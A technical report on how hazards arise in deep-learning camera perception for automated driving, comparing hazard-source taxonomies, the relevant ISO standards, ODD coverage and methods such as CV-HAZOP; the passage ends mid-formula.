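# Sources of safety hazards in deep learning perception systems

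## How a camera-based perception system comes to cause harm

A perception system is the part of a machine that turns sensor data into a description of the machine's surroundings. In automated cars, trains and other machines, much of that data comes from cameras. A deep neural network (DNN) interprets the data. It is a layered mathematical function whose many parameters are learned from examples rather than set by a programmer. When the description is wrong, the machine may act on it and drive through a junction where it should have stopped, or brake hard for an obstacle that does not exist. To prevent this, engineers look for hazard sources, which are underlying issues in the application domain, the data, the network or its evaluation that can create a weakness in perception or hide one. Researchers also call them "safety concerns" or "AI hazards".

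### What the system produces

A camera outputs a grid of pixels, each a few numbers for colour and brightness. The software that plans a car's path instead needs the positions of lanes and other road users. Object detection supplies part of this by drawing a rectangle, called a bounding box, around each object and naming its class, such as pedestrian or traffic sign. Semantic segmentation assigns a class to every pixel, which separates the drivable road from the pavement beside it.

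Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, call tasks such as segmentation dense predictions, because the network gives many answers for each image instead of a single label. If an image has *n* pixels with *k* values each, and there are *c* possible classes, a segmentation network turns *n* × *k* numbers into *n* × *c* numbers. For a two-megapixel colour image and 20 classes, that is 6 million numbers in and 40 million out, so nobody can check the network by going through its possible inputs.

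The network is one stage in a longer pipeline. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) separates low-level perception, which extracts edges, textures and basic shapes, from high-level perception, which combines them into objects and scenes. Further software may then clean up the result or compare it with data from other sensors before a function such as automated emergency braking uses it, so a wrong network output does not necessarily cause a wrong manoeuvre.

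### How engineers train and test the network

Programmers cannot write rules for recognizing objects in images. Nobody can specify, for example, every way in which a pedestrian may appear, as *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (Willers, Sudholt and colleagues, 2020) points out. Engineers instead collect a large set of images and label each with the correct answer, such as a box around every pedestrian.

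Write the images as *x*₁ to *x*ₙ (here *n* counts images) and their labels as *y*₁ to *y*ₙ. For any image the network computes a probability for each possible answer, and these probabilities depend on its parameters, θ. Training looks for the parameters that make the following sum, the loss, as small as possible:

L(θ) = − Σ log p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)

An example adds about 0.01 to the loss if the network gives the correct answer a probability of 0.99, and about 4.6 if the probability is 0.01. A procedure called gradient descent calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times.

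Willers and colleagues stress that a network learns correlations between pixels and labels, without understanding meaning or cause. A person who knows what a stop sign is for can often recognize an odd-looking one, but a network can classify it only by its resemblance to the training images.

Engineers usually divide their labelled images into three sets. They use the training set to fit the network's parameters and the validation set to compare versions of the network and decide when to stop training. They hold back the test set until the end to measure how the network performs on images that played no part in its development. This measurement is reliable only if the test images are sufficiently independent of the others. Neighbouring frames of a video are nearly identical, so a network trained on one and tested on the next will seem more accurate than it is.

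Even a clean test only estimates how well the system will perform, because the training, validation and test sets are all samples of the much wider range of things it could encounter. If none of them contains an unusual stop sign, the test score doesn't show how the system will handle one.

### The operational design domain

A perception system only has to work in certain conditions, which engineers call its operational design domain (ODD). The usual definition comes from J3016, a document of the engineering association SAE. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) summarises it as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system, or a feature of one, "is specifically designed to function". An ODD may restrict weather, geography or time of day, or require that certain kinds of traffic or road be present or absent.

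ODDs differ greatly. ASAM's *OpenODD Concept Paper* describes a motorway function whose ODD is a four-lane divided motorway in dry conditions, and low-speed shuttles that follow fixed routes through towns among pedestrians and cyclists. The shuttles have to recognise every stop sign on their routes, while the motorway function may never need to recognise one. A developer is responsible for weaknesses inside the ODD, and has to consider separately what happens when somebody uses the system outside it.

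An ODD describes operating conditions in human terms, but the network receives pixels. A single specified condition, such as "light rain", can produce an unlimited variety of camera images.

### The chain from source to harm

The account of cause and effect that most of this field uses comes from ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), a standard of the International Organization for Standardization that engineers know by its number, ISO 21448. Abrecht and colleagues add the hazard source at its start. Their example is a car that meets a sign requiring it to stop, of a design that its network has never processed before:

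1. Hazard source: the engineers trained the network without any similar signs.
2. Functional insufficiency: the network cannot reliably recognise signs of this design. The weakness is present in every car that carries the network, from the first day, whether or not anyone knows of it.
3. Triggering condition: the car approaches a junction where such a sign stands.
4. Output insufficiency: the network reports no sign, or the wrong one.
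5. Hazardous behaviour: the car does not stop.

Each of these steps can occur without leading to the next. A network may well classify an unfamiliar sign correctly, and Abrecht and colleagues claim only that a steady supply of unfamiliar input makes errors more likely. The network may also confuse the new sign with a different one that also requires the car to stop, in which case the car still stops and no hazard follows. This would correctly count as a success in a test of the car's behavior alone and as an error in a test of the network alone. But the network still has the weakness, and the next unfamiliar sign may resemble one that lets the car drive on.

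Whether step 5 follows also depends on the rest of the vehicle. ISO (2022) distinguishes a single-point functional insufficiency, which leads directly to hazardous behaviour, from a multiple-point one, which does so only together with insufficiencies in other elements. If the car also has a map of stop signs, and stops when either the map or the camera indicates a sign, then the missed sign leads to hazardous behaviour only if the map omits it too.

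Hazardous behaviour leads to harm only when the scenario contains something like crossing traffic and the people involved fail to bring the situation under control. A car that runs a stop sign on an empty road hurts nobody. If the car relies on a supervising driver, an attentive driver may brake in time.

ISO divides functional insufficiencies into two kinds. A performance insufficiency is a technical limit, such as the range of a sensor or the accuracy of an algorithm. An insufficiency of specification is a gap or error in what the developers set out to build. Output insufficiencies include false alarms as well as misses. In one of ISO's examples, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes.

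Some hazard sources do not fit at the start of the chain. A test set that overlaps with the training set does not change the network, but it conceals the functional insufficiency from the people who decide on release. Willers and colleagues allow for this in their definition, which includes properties that make safety hard to assess as well as direct causes of weakness.

### Faults, insufficiencies and three standards

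In the stop-sign example, the camera, the processor and the program code all work as their designers intended, but the car still fails to stop. This failure is a functional insufficiency. A fault would be a loose connector that blanks the camera image, or a programming slip that swaps two sign classes, and repairing it would restore the intended function. Repair does not correct a functional insufficiency because the parts already work as intended, so a new processor running the same network would miss the same sign.

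The line is partly a convention. ISO concedes that one could interpret functional insufficiencies as systematic faults, and keeps them apart because they call for different measures. Three documents divide the work:

- ISO 26262, which is ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), covers hazards that arise when electrical and electronic systems malfunction, through random hardware failures or through systematic failures such as software errors.
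- ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise from functional insufficiencies, including those that reasonably foreseeable misuse brings out, in functions that depend on complex sensors and algorithms.
- ISO/PAS 8800, which is ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers the AI elements of safety-related vehicle systems and adapts the other two documents to them.

A project may need two of these standards or all three. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg et al., 2025) studied a neural estimator of battery charge, which needed only ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 because it uses no complex sensors. A DNN that processes camera images also needs ISO 21448.

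Abbaspour and colleagues construct a case in which engineers who stop at ISO 26262 could leave a risk unassessed. A car offers hands-off driving on motorways only. While it is on a similar road close to a motorway, the perception system wrongly places it on the motorway, and the driver accepts the offer to let go of the wheel. Under ISO 26262, engineers rate this hazard by its severity, how often the situation arises and how well people can control it. Here the ratings combine to "QM", for quality management, which means that the standard's special safety requirements do not apply, and an engineer could mistake this for a finding that the hazard is harmless. Under ISO 21448, as Abbaspour and colleagues read it, the developer must still assess the remaining risk because the same severity and controllability ratings are both above zero.

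References date ISO/PAS 8800 to either 2024 or 2025. The first edition appeared in December 2024, according to its title page and ISO's catalogue. The 2025 date may come from national adoptions, such as the identical text sold by the Swedish standards body SIS as *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2025). ISO's catalogue lists both ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 as "to be revised", so users should check for newer editions.

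### One missed sign, several sources

When a car runs a stop sign, the log entry may show only that the network detected no sign. Several quite different sequences of events can lead to that entry. Abrecht and colleagues describe two, and ISO's examples of uncommon signs and of misuse include two more.

| What lies behind the miss | What triggers it | A remedy that reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| The network is brittle: small, well-chosen changes to an image alter its output | An adversarial patch, a printed pattern designed to mislead networks, is in view | Training on manipulated images; combining the camera with other sensors |
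| The training data held no similar sign | A sign of unfamiliar design | More varied data; a monitor that flags unfamiliar input during driving |
| The specification left the sign out | The uncommon sign stands on the route | A corrected specification, with new data and tests to match |
| The function is for highways only | A driver switches it on in town | A position check that blocks activation outside the ODD |

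These causes need different remedies. Training on many more pictures of rare signs may not help against the patch, and training on manipulated pictures of ordinary signs does not supply the rare ones. Where the specification is at fault, new data may fix the current network, but the next one will probably have the same gap because nobody is required to collect pictures of such signs. In the highway case, the network may not need to change.

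The patch is hard to classify under the standards. ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats, and a patch that somebody puts up on purpose looks like an attack, although the attacker changes only the street, not the car's software. Abrecht and colleagues nevertheless treat it as a triggering condition. That seems reasonable when the aim is to find sources of hazards, since Willers and colleagues note that noise and certain weather conditions can also expose brittleness without an attacker.

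The main reason to classify hazards by origin is that the right remedy depends on the cause. Abrecht and colleagues doubt that developers can correct output insufficiencies directly, and argue that doing so would not be enough anyway, because very different triggering conditions can produce the same wrong output. Skoglund and colleagues similarly argue that the root cause of a failed test determines whether to change the safety requirements, the model, the dataset or the development process. Some remedies address more than one source, however. Combining sensors, for instance, helps against both brittleness and predictions that flicker from one frame to the next.

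Abrecht and colleagues also argue that a team can reuse its list of hazard sources across projects, because the sources depend on the kind of application and the network's task. A remedy, however, usually has to be developed, and its effect measured, on a particular system.

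## Choosing a scheme for classifying the sources

Engineers can group hazard sources by where they arise, by the quality the network lacks as a result, or by the kind of doubt that remains about an output. The choice affects which sources they find. A team that works from a list of missing qualities will test the network for each one, but may never look at how annotators labelled its images.

### Four categories and fourteen sources

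The scheme by Abrecht and colleagues at Bosch is the best starting point for tracing errors to their origins because it classifies sources by where they arise. The last column of the table gives the matching entry in the older list by Willers and colleagues, with nine "safety concerns" numbered SC-1 to SC-9.

| Category | Source | In plain words | 2020 list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-world context | Limited specifiability of the ODD | Nobody can describe the operating conditions down to the last detail | SC-1, split |
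| Open-world context | Insufficient coverage of the ODD | A finite set of images leaves out parts of the real world | SC-1, split |
| Open-world context | Distribution shift over time | The world changes after training, or a sensor ages | SC-2 |
| Data and dataset preparation | Leakage | Information from the test data finds its way into development | SC-7 |
| Data and dataset preparation | Insufficient label quality | Wrong or imprecise labels teach the network errors and distort its test results | SC-8 |
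| Data and dataset preparation | Data bias | Some cases are so common or so rare in the data that the network treats them in ways nobody intended | SC-1, split |
| Data and dataset preparation | Domain mismatch | The development images differ in kind from those in use, for instance because they come from another camera or a simulator | SC-1, split |
| DNN characteristics | Idiosyncrasies of model building | Choices of architecture, loss or training data have side effects | New |
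| DNN characteristics | Uncertainty quantification challenges | The network's stated confidence is a poor guide to whether it is right | SC-5, extended |
| DNN characteristics | Brittleness | Changes to an image that leave its meaning intact alter the output | SC-6 |
| DNN characteristics | Incomprehensibility | People cannot follow how the network arrives at its output | SC-3 |
| Analysis and evaluation | Misalignment of intention, specification and implementation | What people want, what they write down and what the network learns all differ | New |
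| Analysis and evaluation | Safety-agnostic performance evaluation | Average scores count harmless and dangerous errors alike | SC-9, extended |
| Analysis and evaluation | Unknown predictions for rare cases | Nobody knows how the network handles situations that the test data lacks | SC-4 |

This report lists each issue under its main origin, even if the issue also causes harm elsewhere. Poor labels, for example, damage both training and test results, but fixing them is up to the people who prepare the data.

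### From nine concerns to fourteen

Six of the nine older concerns remain in the new list, with little changed except their names. The largest change was to SC-1, "Data distribution is not a good approximation of real world", which covered several different problems. Engineers can only analyse influences such as daylight or clothing in human terms, and will overlook some. They may collect too many images of one thing and too few of another. The camera may also sit at a slightly different angle in each variant of the car. Abrecht and colleagues replaced SC-1 with four concerns, two in the open-world category and two in the data category.

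The new entry for coverage is about whether the data matches the ODD, while the one for bias is about whether the data gives the network the properties that its developers want. A dataset can match the ODD perfectly and still produce a biased network, because it will contain fewer wheelchair users than walking pedestrians, as real streets do.

Two other concerns became broader. SC-5 dealt mainly with overconfident networks, and its successor also covers the different kinds of uncertainty and the methods each requires. SC-9 was about metrics that don't account for safety. The revised entry also covers test sets with too many easy images and outputs that arrive too late.

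The two new entries came from engineers' feedback. The 2020 list treated the training process as a black box. The revision covers the design choices within that process because a team that knows its own choices can check them, for instance by asking whether an assumption behind its artificially altered training images is valid. The entry on misalignment is more debatable. Abrecht and colleagues concede that intentions and requirements arguably belong to systems and safety engineering, outside the network. They include the entry because training creates a network's behaviour implicitly, without anyone implementing a written specification line by line, so systems, safety and machine-learning engineers have to agree on intentions and requirements together.

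The number fourteen comes from expert discussion, and no experiment has shown that the list is complete, so a team should be ready to add to it.

### Schemes built on missing properties

Several groups classify what the network lacks. Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger (2020), in *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems*, where HAD stands for highly automated driving, name five deficits:

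- Lack of generalization: accuracy drops when images differ from the training data. A network trained on European-looking cities does worse in Asia.
- Lack of robustness: disturbances such as dust, raindrops or squashed insects on the lens degrade the output.
- Lack of explainability: engineers cannot establish which features of the image led to the output.
- Lack of plausibility: the network reports things that cannot exist, such as a pedestrian of impossible size, or gives a wrong answer with high confidence.
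- Lack of efficiency: the network needs more time, memory or computation than the car can spare, which also limits the use of redundant networks.

This scheme suits a team that is planning tests, since each deficit suggests something to measure. But poor generalization gets the same label whether it comes from a gap in the data, a bad choice of architecture or a change in the world. Sämann and colleagues therefore classify causes separately. "Inherited" causes, which they accept as given, lie in the principles of current AI. "Acquired" causes lie in the specification of the ODD and data, the design of the network, its training and the processing of its output. Abrecht and colleagues contrast the five missing properties with their own focus on underlying sources. They slightly overstate the difference, because the acquired causes are themselves a short list of sources, although that list leaves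 out evaluation.

Efficiency is not listed separately among the fourteen sources. Abrecht and colleagues treat it as another property to evaluate, because a late prediction can do the same damage as a false one. A team would notice a slow network during evaluation, but the cause will often be the choice of architecture, so it makes sense to look under model building as well.

*Structuring the Safety Argumentation for Deep Neural Network Based Perception* (Schwalbe et al., 2020) lists a different set of four deficits: black-box nature, simple performance issues, incorrect internal logic and instability. The list is meant for building a safety case, a documented argument that the system is acceptably safe. The paper breaks down the safety requirements for each deficit until evidence can support them, and illustrates the method with pedestrian detection. Sämann is a co-author, as is Shervin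 Raafatnia, who also worked on both Bosch lists, so the same people evidently found different classifications useful for different purposes.

Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, call inherited causes "nature" and acquired causes "nurture". Nurture includes biased data, insufficient training and poor labelling, which better data or training can often correct. Nature includes the lack of causal reasoning and is much harder to change. The division helps a team recognise when more data may not help. It is less useful for classifying deficits, since one deficit can have both origins. A network may be hard to explain because its makers documented it badly or because it works by statistical association. Authors also draw the boundary in different places. Sämann and colleagues count all choices of network design as acquired,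 while Pavlitska and colleagues place "intrinsic architectural properties" under nature.

Pavlitska and colleagues used Sämann's five deficits to rate risks, after considering the properties in two standards documents. They report that ISO/PAS 8800 lists robustness, generalization capability, reliability, predictability, bias and fairness among the properties of a model, which they found too broad for perception in cars. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on functional safety and AI systems, has a list for automotive cameras: specifiability, generalization, domain shift, robustness, diversity and confidence. They judged this list to be less closely tied to the technical behaviour of networks. It also mixes qualities of a network, such as generalization, with changes in its input, such as domain shift. Both lists have the advantage of official standing. A team that has to show conformity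 with either document will need to map its own scheme to that document's terms.

### Schemes built on uncertainty

Another scheme classifies the sources of uncertainty in a network's output. *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI* (Kläs, 2018) describes a model by Kläs and Anna Maria Vollmer that has three layers, like an onion. The core is model fit, the errors the network makes even under good conditions. The middle layer is data quality, the additional errors caused by inputs such as dark or blurred images. The outer layer is scope compliance, the likelihood that the network is being used in the setting its developers intended. A sign-recognition network tested on German traffic signs, for example, is out of scope on American roads. Changes to the signs over time can have a similar effect. Kläs notes that Germany introduced, changed or retired more than 40 traffic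 signs in 2017.

This scheme's strength is that a machine can apply it while running. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) describes a "wrapper" around the network that adds two models. One compares facts such as the vehicle's GPS position with the intended scope. The other uses a decision tree, a series of branching questions about the quality of the input, to estimate how likely an error is under current conditions. The wrapper then combines the two estimates.

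A cautious way to do so is to assume that every output outside the scope is wrong. If *s* is the probability of being out of scope and *q* the probability of an error within it, the total uncertainty is

u = 1 − (1 − s)(1 − q)

With *s* = 0.02 and *q* = 0.05, *u* is about 0.07. The car might slow down when *u* passes a threshold, but we can't tell from *u* what went wrong in development. Mislabelled training images would show up as poor model fit, or not at all if the test images had the same wrong labels.

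Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, use layers for a different purpose, which is to judge how far anyone can trust a safety argument. They distinguish uncertainty about the input space and the task, about the data, and about the model. All of it feeds into assurance uncertainty, the doubt about whether the argument is complete and valid. In simplified form, the failure rate that matters in use is

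R = Σ p(i) · f(i)

where *p*(*i*) is the probability of meeting input *i* on the road, and *f*(*i*) is 1 if the output violates the safety requirements and 0 if it does not. Nobody knows *p*(*i*) for real traffic, so engineers usually estimate the rate by giving every test image the same weight.

Suppose a network misses pedestrians in 1% of daytime images and 10% of night-time images. If a tenth of the test images show night, the estimated miss rate is 1.9%. If the car drives at night 40% of the time, the true rate is 4.6%, although the network is the same and every test result is correct. Burton and Herd call the difference between the two rates an "assurance gap", and expect engineers to need both statistics and qualitative arguments to close it. Weaknesses in evaluation fit naturally into their scheme. It is less convenient as a checklist, because its layers are broad, and the data layer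 alone covers everything from sampling to labels.

### A list for practitioners

Bakhshi Germi and Rahtu (2022) wrote *A Practical Overview of Safety Concerns and Mitigation Methods* for developers of visual networks to use directly. They criticised earlier work as either too vague to apply or too shallow to cover every concern. Their nine concerns are an incomplete dataset, an inadequate dataset, an insufficient or noisy dataset, an ill-matched architecture, unfitting metrics, incompatible benchmarks, black-box behaviour, defective hardware and a hostile environment.

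Bakhshi Germi and Rahtu, like Abrecht and colleagues, look for underlying causes, and most items on their single list would fit somewhere in the four categories. Defective hardware is the exception, because Abrecht and colleagues assume a system that is otherwise free of faults and leave broken components to ISO 26262. For a small team without a separate functional-safety process, the single list may be safer because it includes a reminder to check the hardware. For a carmaker that already applies ISO 26262, that item duplicates work. The list has no separate entry for a faulty specification, which is a more serious omission for a machine that operates in public traffic.

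### One missed pedestrian under three schemes

Suppose a car is driving through a town at dusk with raindrops on its camera lens. A person in a wheelchair crosses the road, and the network fails to detect them. Investigators find that the training images include very few wheelchair users and that the final test report gave one average score for all pedestrians.

Under the scheme of Abrecht and colleagues, the investigators would record several candidate sources. The shortage of wheelchair users counts as insufficient coverage if they are more common in the ODD than in the data, or as data bias if their proportion was realistic but too small for the network to learn from. A network that fails because of a few raindrops is brittle. The single average score belongs under safety-agnostic evaluation, and explains why nobody noticed the problem before release. Each entry identifies work that somebody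 can change, although the classification alone does not establish which source caused this miss.

Sämann's five properties lead to a different result. The network either generalizes poorly to wheelchair users or is not robust to rain. Testing it separately on clear images of wheelchair users and rainy images of people walking could show which explanation is right. This characterises the weakness quickly, but the analysis leaves out the test report because it isn't a property of the network.

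Using the onion model means asking what the car could have known at the time. Dusk and raindrops are data quality problems that the car could have detected, so it could have trusted its camera less and slowed down. The town was within scope. The shortage of wheelchair users falls under model fit, where it is easy to miss because it would barely affect a figure averaged over all pedestrians.

A team could reasonably use the four categories for the investigation, the missing properties for the test plan and the onion model for monitoring on the road. If it can keep only one scheme as its master list, choosing the four categories loses the least information, because only they record the fault in the test report.

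### Sources that hide weaknesses

Abrecht and colleagues define a safety concern as "a source of a functional insufficiency in the DNN". The concerns they list under analysis and evaluation fit this definition poorly, as does leakage, which they list under data, because these concerns mostly hide insufficiencies that have other sources.

A misleading metric can still contribute to a weakness indirectly, by ranking the worse of two networks higher and so leading developers to release that one for use on the road.

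The wider 2020 definition fits better, but only if read generously, because Willers and colleagues had in mind the black-box character of the system, and a leaky test set is a defect of the development process. It is practical to use the wider definition and note beside each entry whether it creates weaknesses, hides them or does both. This distinction matters because repairing the test set does not make the car safer until somebody acts on the new results.

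### Overlapping entries

Several entries overlap. Distribution shift over time and domain mismatch both describe a difference between the development data and the data encountered in use. Insufficient coverage in the open-world category is closely related to unknown predictions for rare cases in the evaluation category.

Abrecht and colleagues accept this overlap and see no harm in it. A mitigation that works on the overlap helps with every source involved. For example, a detector for drifting input data can help with both kinds of shift. They keep two entries because developers have more control over one cause than the other. A developer can choose which camera records the training images but cannot control whether electric scooters appear on the streets. A single entry would hide this difference from the engineers who have to respond.

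Listing a failure under several sources works well when the list is meant to make sure nothing is forgotten, but less well when a team counts failures by source. If one missed scooter appears under three sources, the source totals will add up to more than the number of failures, and a manager could misread them as shares of the risk. Teams that keep such statistics should name one main source for each failure and record the others as contributing.

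### The open world is not only an AI problem

Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) raise a more fundamental objection in *What's Really Different with AI?*, a position paper by researchers at TU Braunschweig and engineers from companies including Mercedes-Benz, MAN and Infineon. They argue that research, standards and regulation separate AI-related challenges from others "too stringently". An automated vehicle has to cope with situations its developers could not foresee, even if people wrote all its software by hand.

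They illustrate this with a hypothetical car approaching a row of parked vehicles, where a pedestrian is about to step out into the road. The hazardous behaviour is to continue along the lane too fast to brake in time. The functional insufficiency is that the car cannot predict what hidden pedestrians will do, and it results from a specification that omitted hidden areas where people might be. The analysis up to this point does not depend on how the car is built. Machine learning comes in only at the next step. If a network perceives the scene, its training data must contain labelled hidden areas. Engineers who had begun with the network might have collected more pictures of half-hidden pedestrians, which would not help with someone completely out of view.

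Nolte and colleagues call for a clear conceptual separation of the two kinds of risk, and regard labels, class distributions and the black-box character of networks as specific to AI. But they oppose analysing the two kinds separately from the start. They propose that engineers first analyse the behaviour of the whole vehicle, without assuming any particular technology, and then trace its requirements down to the data and the network.

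They cite ISO/PAS 8800 and the work of Schnitzer and colleagues, who classify AI safety concerns along three axes, among others, as examples of too strong a contrast. The criticism largely does not apply to the Bosch scheme, which they do not discuss. Abrecht and colleagues state that the categories "open-world context" and "analysis and evaluation" concern any component of an automated driving system, and that only the data and network categories are specific to deep learning.

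The objection still matters for how a team uses the scheme. The descriptions in the open-world category are mostly about images and datasets, so machine-learning engineers could easily work through them on their own and miss the hidden pedestrian. It would be better to examine this category once for the whole vehicle and derive the network's data requirements from the result.

### Where the scheme applies

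Abrecht and colleagues wrote their list for networks that learn from labelled data, or by related methods that supply some of the labels automatically, and whose outputs do not feed back into their later inputs. The networks are also non-recurrent, meaning they carry no memory from one frame to the next. This is a restriction for video, where Sämann and colleagues recommend considering recurrent networks because they can exploit the continuity between frames.

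The list applies only if the rest of the system stays the same. If a carmaker adds a radar or changes how it combines its sensors, the camera network's task may change, and the team has to reconsider which sources matter. The list also applies only if people use the system as intended, so it does not cover a highway system used on a mountain road. Such misuse can still cause a failure, as it did when a highway function used in town missed a sign. Teams therefore need a separate analysis of misuse under ISO 21448.

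End-to-end driving, in which a learned system goes from sensor data to driving decisions without separately built stages, is also excluded. Abrecht and colleagues note that it involves additional ways of learning and additional challenges. Such a system may never output a list of pedestrians that engineers could compare with labels, so it can be hard to tell whether the system missed one.

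## Finding the sources in the application domain

Engineers can look for three sources of hazards before they have chosen a network or recorded any images: nobody can describe the operational design domain (ODD) completely, no dataset can cover it, and it changes after training.

### What a description of the ODD leaves out

Abrecht and colleagues point out that a description of an intersection for route planning needs only lanes, traffic lights, signs and road users, while a description for a camera also needs lighting, weather, colours and textures. A complete description at the level of pixels is impossible. Zendel (2023) calculates in *Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications* that a small greyscale image of 640 by 480 pixels with 256 brightness levels can take 256^307,200 forms, or about 10^739,811. Most of these are noise, but nobody can define mathematically which of the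 others show a tree.

An operational design domain (ODD) description covers the distribution of real-world conditions, such as how often it rains or how often a cyclist crosses. The network receives a different distribution, that of the camera's pixel values. Lowering the camera's exposure changes almost every pixel but leaves the weather, road and traffic the same. When a police officer waves cars through a red light, the situation changes completely but only a few hundred pixels differ.

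*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes images from BDD100K, a large collection of driving scenes, using both words for weather, scene and time of day and measurements of brightness, clarity and contrast. The object detector misread one image described as "clear, highway, daytime". These words suggest easy driving conditions, so an engineer who read only the words would not expect a failure.

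Gaps in the description of the application domain lead to functional insufficiencies because teams collect data according to that description. If "daytime" includes the deep shade under a bridge but nobody wrote that down, the training set may contain no such images. The resulting errors cluster inside a category that the specification treats as uniform. The team can then split the category and collect images for the new part.

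To reduce the problem in advance, Abrecht and colleagues recommend using the operational design domain (ODD) to decide where and when to record, then recording in the real world so that the images include details nobody specified. A test track or simulator contains mostly what someone thought to put there.

### Why a million images leave gaps

Suppose an operational design domain (ODD) has eight factors, such as weather, lighting and road type, with five possible values each. That gives 5⁸ = 390,625 combinations, so a million images would average fewer than three per combination.

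Coverage is worse in practice because images are not spread evenly across the combinations. If each factor has one common value that applies 80% of the time and four uncommon ones at 5% each, and the factors are independent, the most common combination takes up about 168,000 of the million images. For a combination with five or more uncommon values, the expected number of images is at most 0.16. These combinations make up 94% of the total (368,640) but only about 1% of driving. A person who drives an hour a day would still spend about four minutes a week in situations of which the dataset probably holds no example. The long tail consists of very many such situations, each rare but together too common to ignore.

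Rare objects raise the same difficulty. A type of object that appears once in 100,000 frames appears about ten times in a million. If the frames come from a video with ten frames per second, all ten may show the same object during one second. Even if they show ten different objects of that type, a team that reserves a tenth of its data for the final test has only about one image to measure performance on.

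Training data contains few examples of uncommon objects or conditions, so the network may handle them badly. Abrecht and colleagues note that a rare event with severe consequences can matter as much for safety as a frequent one with mild consequences, so frequency alone is a poor guide to what data to collect. Poor coverage lowers accuracy on uncommon cases, but evaluation can detect this only if the test set contains enough of them.

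A team cannot cover every combination of values, but it can set a reachable goal, such as requiring every pair of values to occur. Eight factors form 28 pairs, each with 25 combinations of values, so there are only 700 requirements. Testing on such data would reveal a network that fails in rain at night, but could miss one that fails only at a tunnel entrance in rain at night. The team can then collect extra images of rare situations with severe consequences. Abrecht and colleagues expect an argument that whatever remains unknown adds sufficiently little to the residual risk.

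### Searching from the scene: CV-HAZOP

Driving with a camera mostly records common situations. To search for uncommon ones, engineers can borrow the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) from the chemical industry. A HAZOP team divides a plant into parts, lists parameters such as flow and pressure, and combines each parameter with guide words such as "no", "more" and "less". For each combination, the team asks what the deviation would mean and what it could cause.

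Zendel and three colleagues adapted this method to computer vision as CV-HAZOP. Their model follows light on its way to the algorithm through seven "locations": light sources, the medium (such as air or fog), a single object, several objects together, the camera's optics, its electronics, and the algorithm. They described these with 52 parameters and applied 17 guide words, including ones for space and time such as "behind" and "faster". This gave 884 combinations. Some had no sensible meaning and others had several, and after a year's work the list held 947 meaningful entries. Some examples:

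| Location and parameter | Guide word | What may happen |
|---|---|---|
| Light source: intensity | More | Brightly lit objects are overexposed |
| Medium: particles | Faster | Blurred particles hide the scene |
| Objects: positions | Spatial periodic | The algorithm confuses similar objects in a regular row |
| Objects: reflectance | Close | The algorithm takes a large reflection for a real scene |
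| Camera optics: aperture | Where else | Reflections between lenses create a ghost that looks like an object |
| Camera electronics: exposure | Less | Dark areas lose their detail |

Each entry is a candidate triggering condition. Whether it triggers anything depends on the network.

Zendel and colleagues applied the list to stereo vision, which estimates distance by matching the images of two cameras. Six experts judged 289 of the 947 entries relevant, rejected 552, and could not decide on 106 from the images alone. They then searched three well-known datasets for the relevant entries. KITTI, a set of road scenes from Karlsruhe, contained 76 of them, or about a quarter. Two sets of indoor scenes contained 57 and 34. All three largely lacked effects of the medium, of the sensor and of several light sources acting together. A team can use such counts to compare datasets, and can collect new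 images to cover each missing entry.

The experts also outlined the places where they saw hazards and compared the errors of six stereo algorithms there with the errors over whole images. The error rate was 1.07 to 2.31 times as high in the outlined areas, depending on the algorithm and dataset, though the difference was not statistically significant for one algorithm. Randomly placed boxes of the same size showed no such increase, so the effect does not come from looking at small areas.

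This is good evidence that people working with the list can point to difficult parts of an image. The experiment did not include experts working without a list, so it does not show that the list improves their accuracy. The algorithms followed hand-written matching rules, so a DNN may fail in other places. Zendel later used the list to build WildDash, a test set of road scenes from around the world that lets developers measure how much each type of hazard lowers a network's score.

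### Searching from the output: Molloy and McDermid

CV-HAZOP produces a long list of hazards but does not rank them by danger to a particular vehicle. Molloy and McDermid (2022), in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*, instead start with the description of the surroundings that the perception system passes to the software that plans the car's path. That software has to treat the description as true, so they look for ways it could differ dangerously from reality.

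The analysis uses ten guide words. "Not" means that the system misses an element of the scene, "as well as" that it reports one that does not exist, and "other than" that it assigns the wrong class. "More" covers several false elements, "less" covers several missing ones, and "part of" covers incomplete detection. "Reverse" means that a value has the wrong sign, as when the system reports that an approaching pedestrian is walking away from the car. "Early" and "late" concern timing. "Intermittent" was added for objects that appear, vanish and reappear, or keep changing class.

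A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, illustrates the last two. An Uber test car repeatedly changed its classification of Elaine Herzberg, and each time the software discarded the record of her movement, which it needed to predict her path. The car identified her as a pedestrian only 1.2 seconds before hitting her. The changes in classification looked harmless but became dangerous because of how another component handled them.

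Molloy and McDermid apply the guide words within a described scenario, which includes the type of road, the goal, any restrictions and the conditions for success and failure. For every deviation they record the resulting hazard, the consequences in each situation and possible causes. They then derive safety requirements where appropriate.

Their main example is a camera that keeps a car in the centre of its lane. If the system recognises more lane markings than exist, the car may cross into another lane, which on a main road may carry oncoming traffic. If it predicts less curvature than the road has, the car enters the bend too fast. The sideways acceleration in a bend is

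a = v² / r

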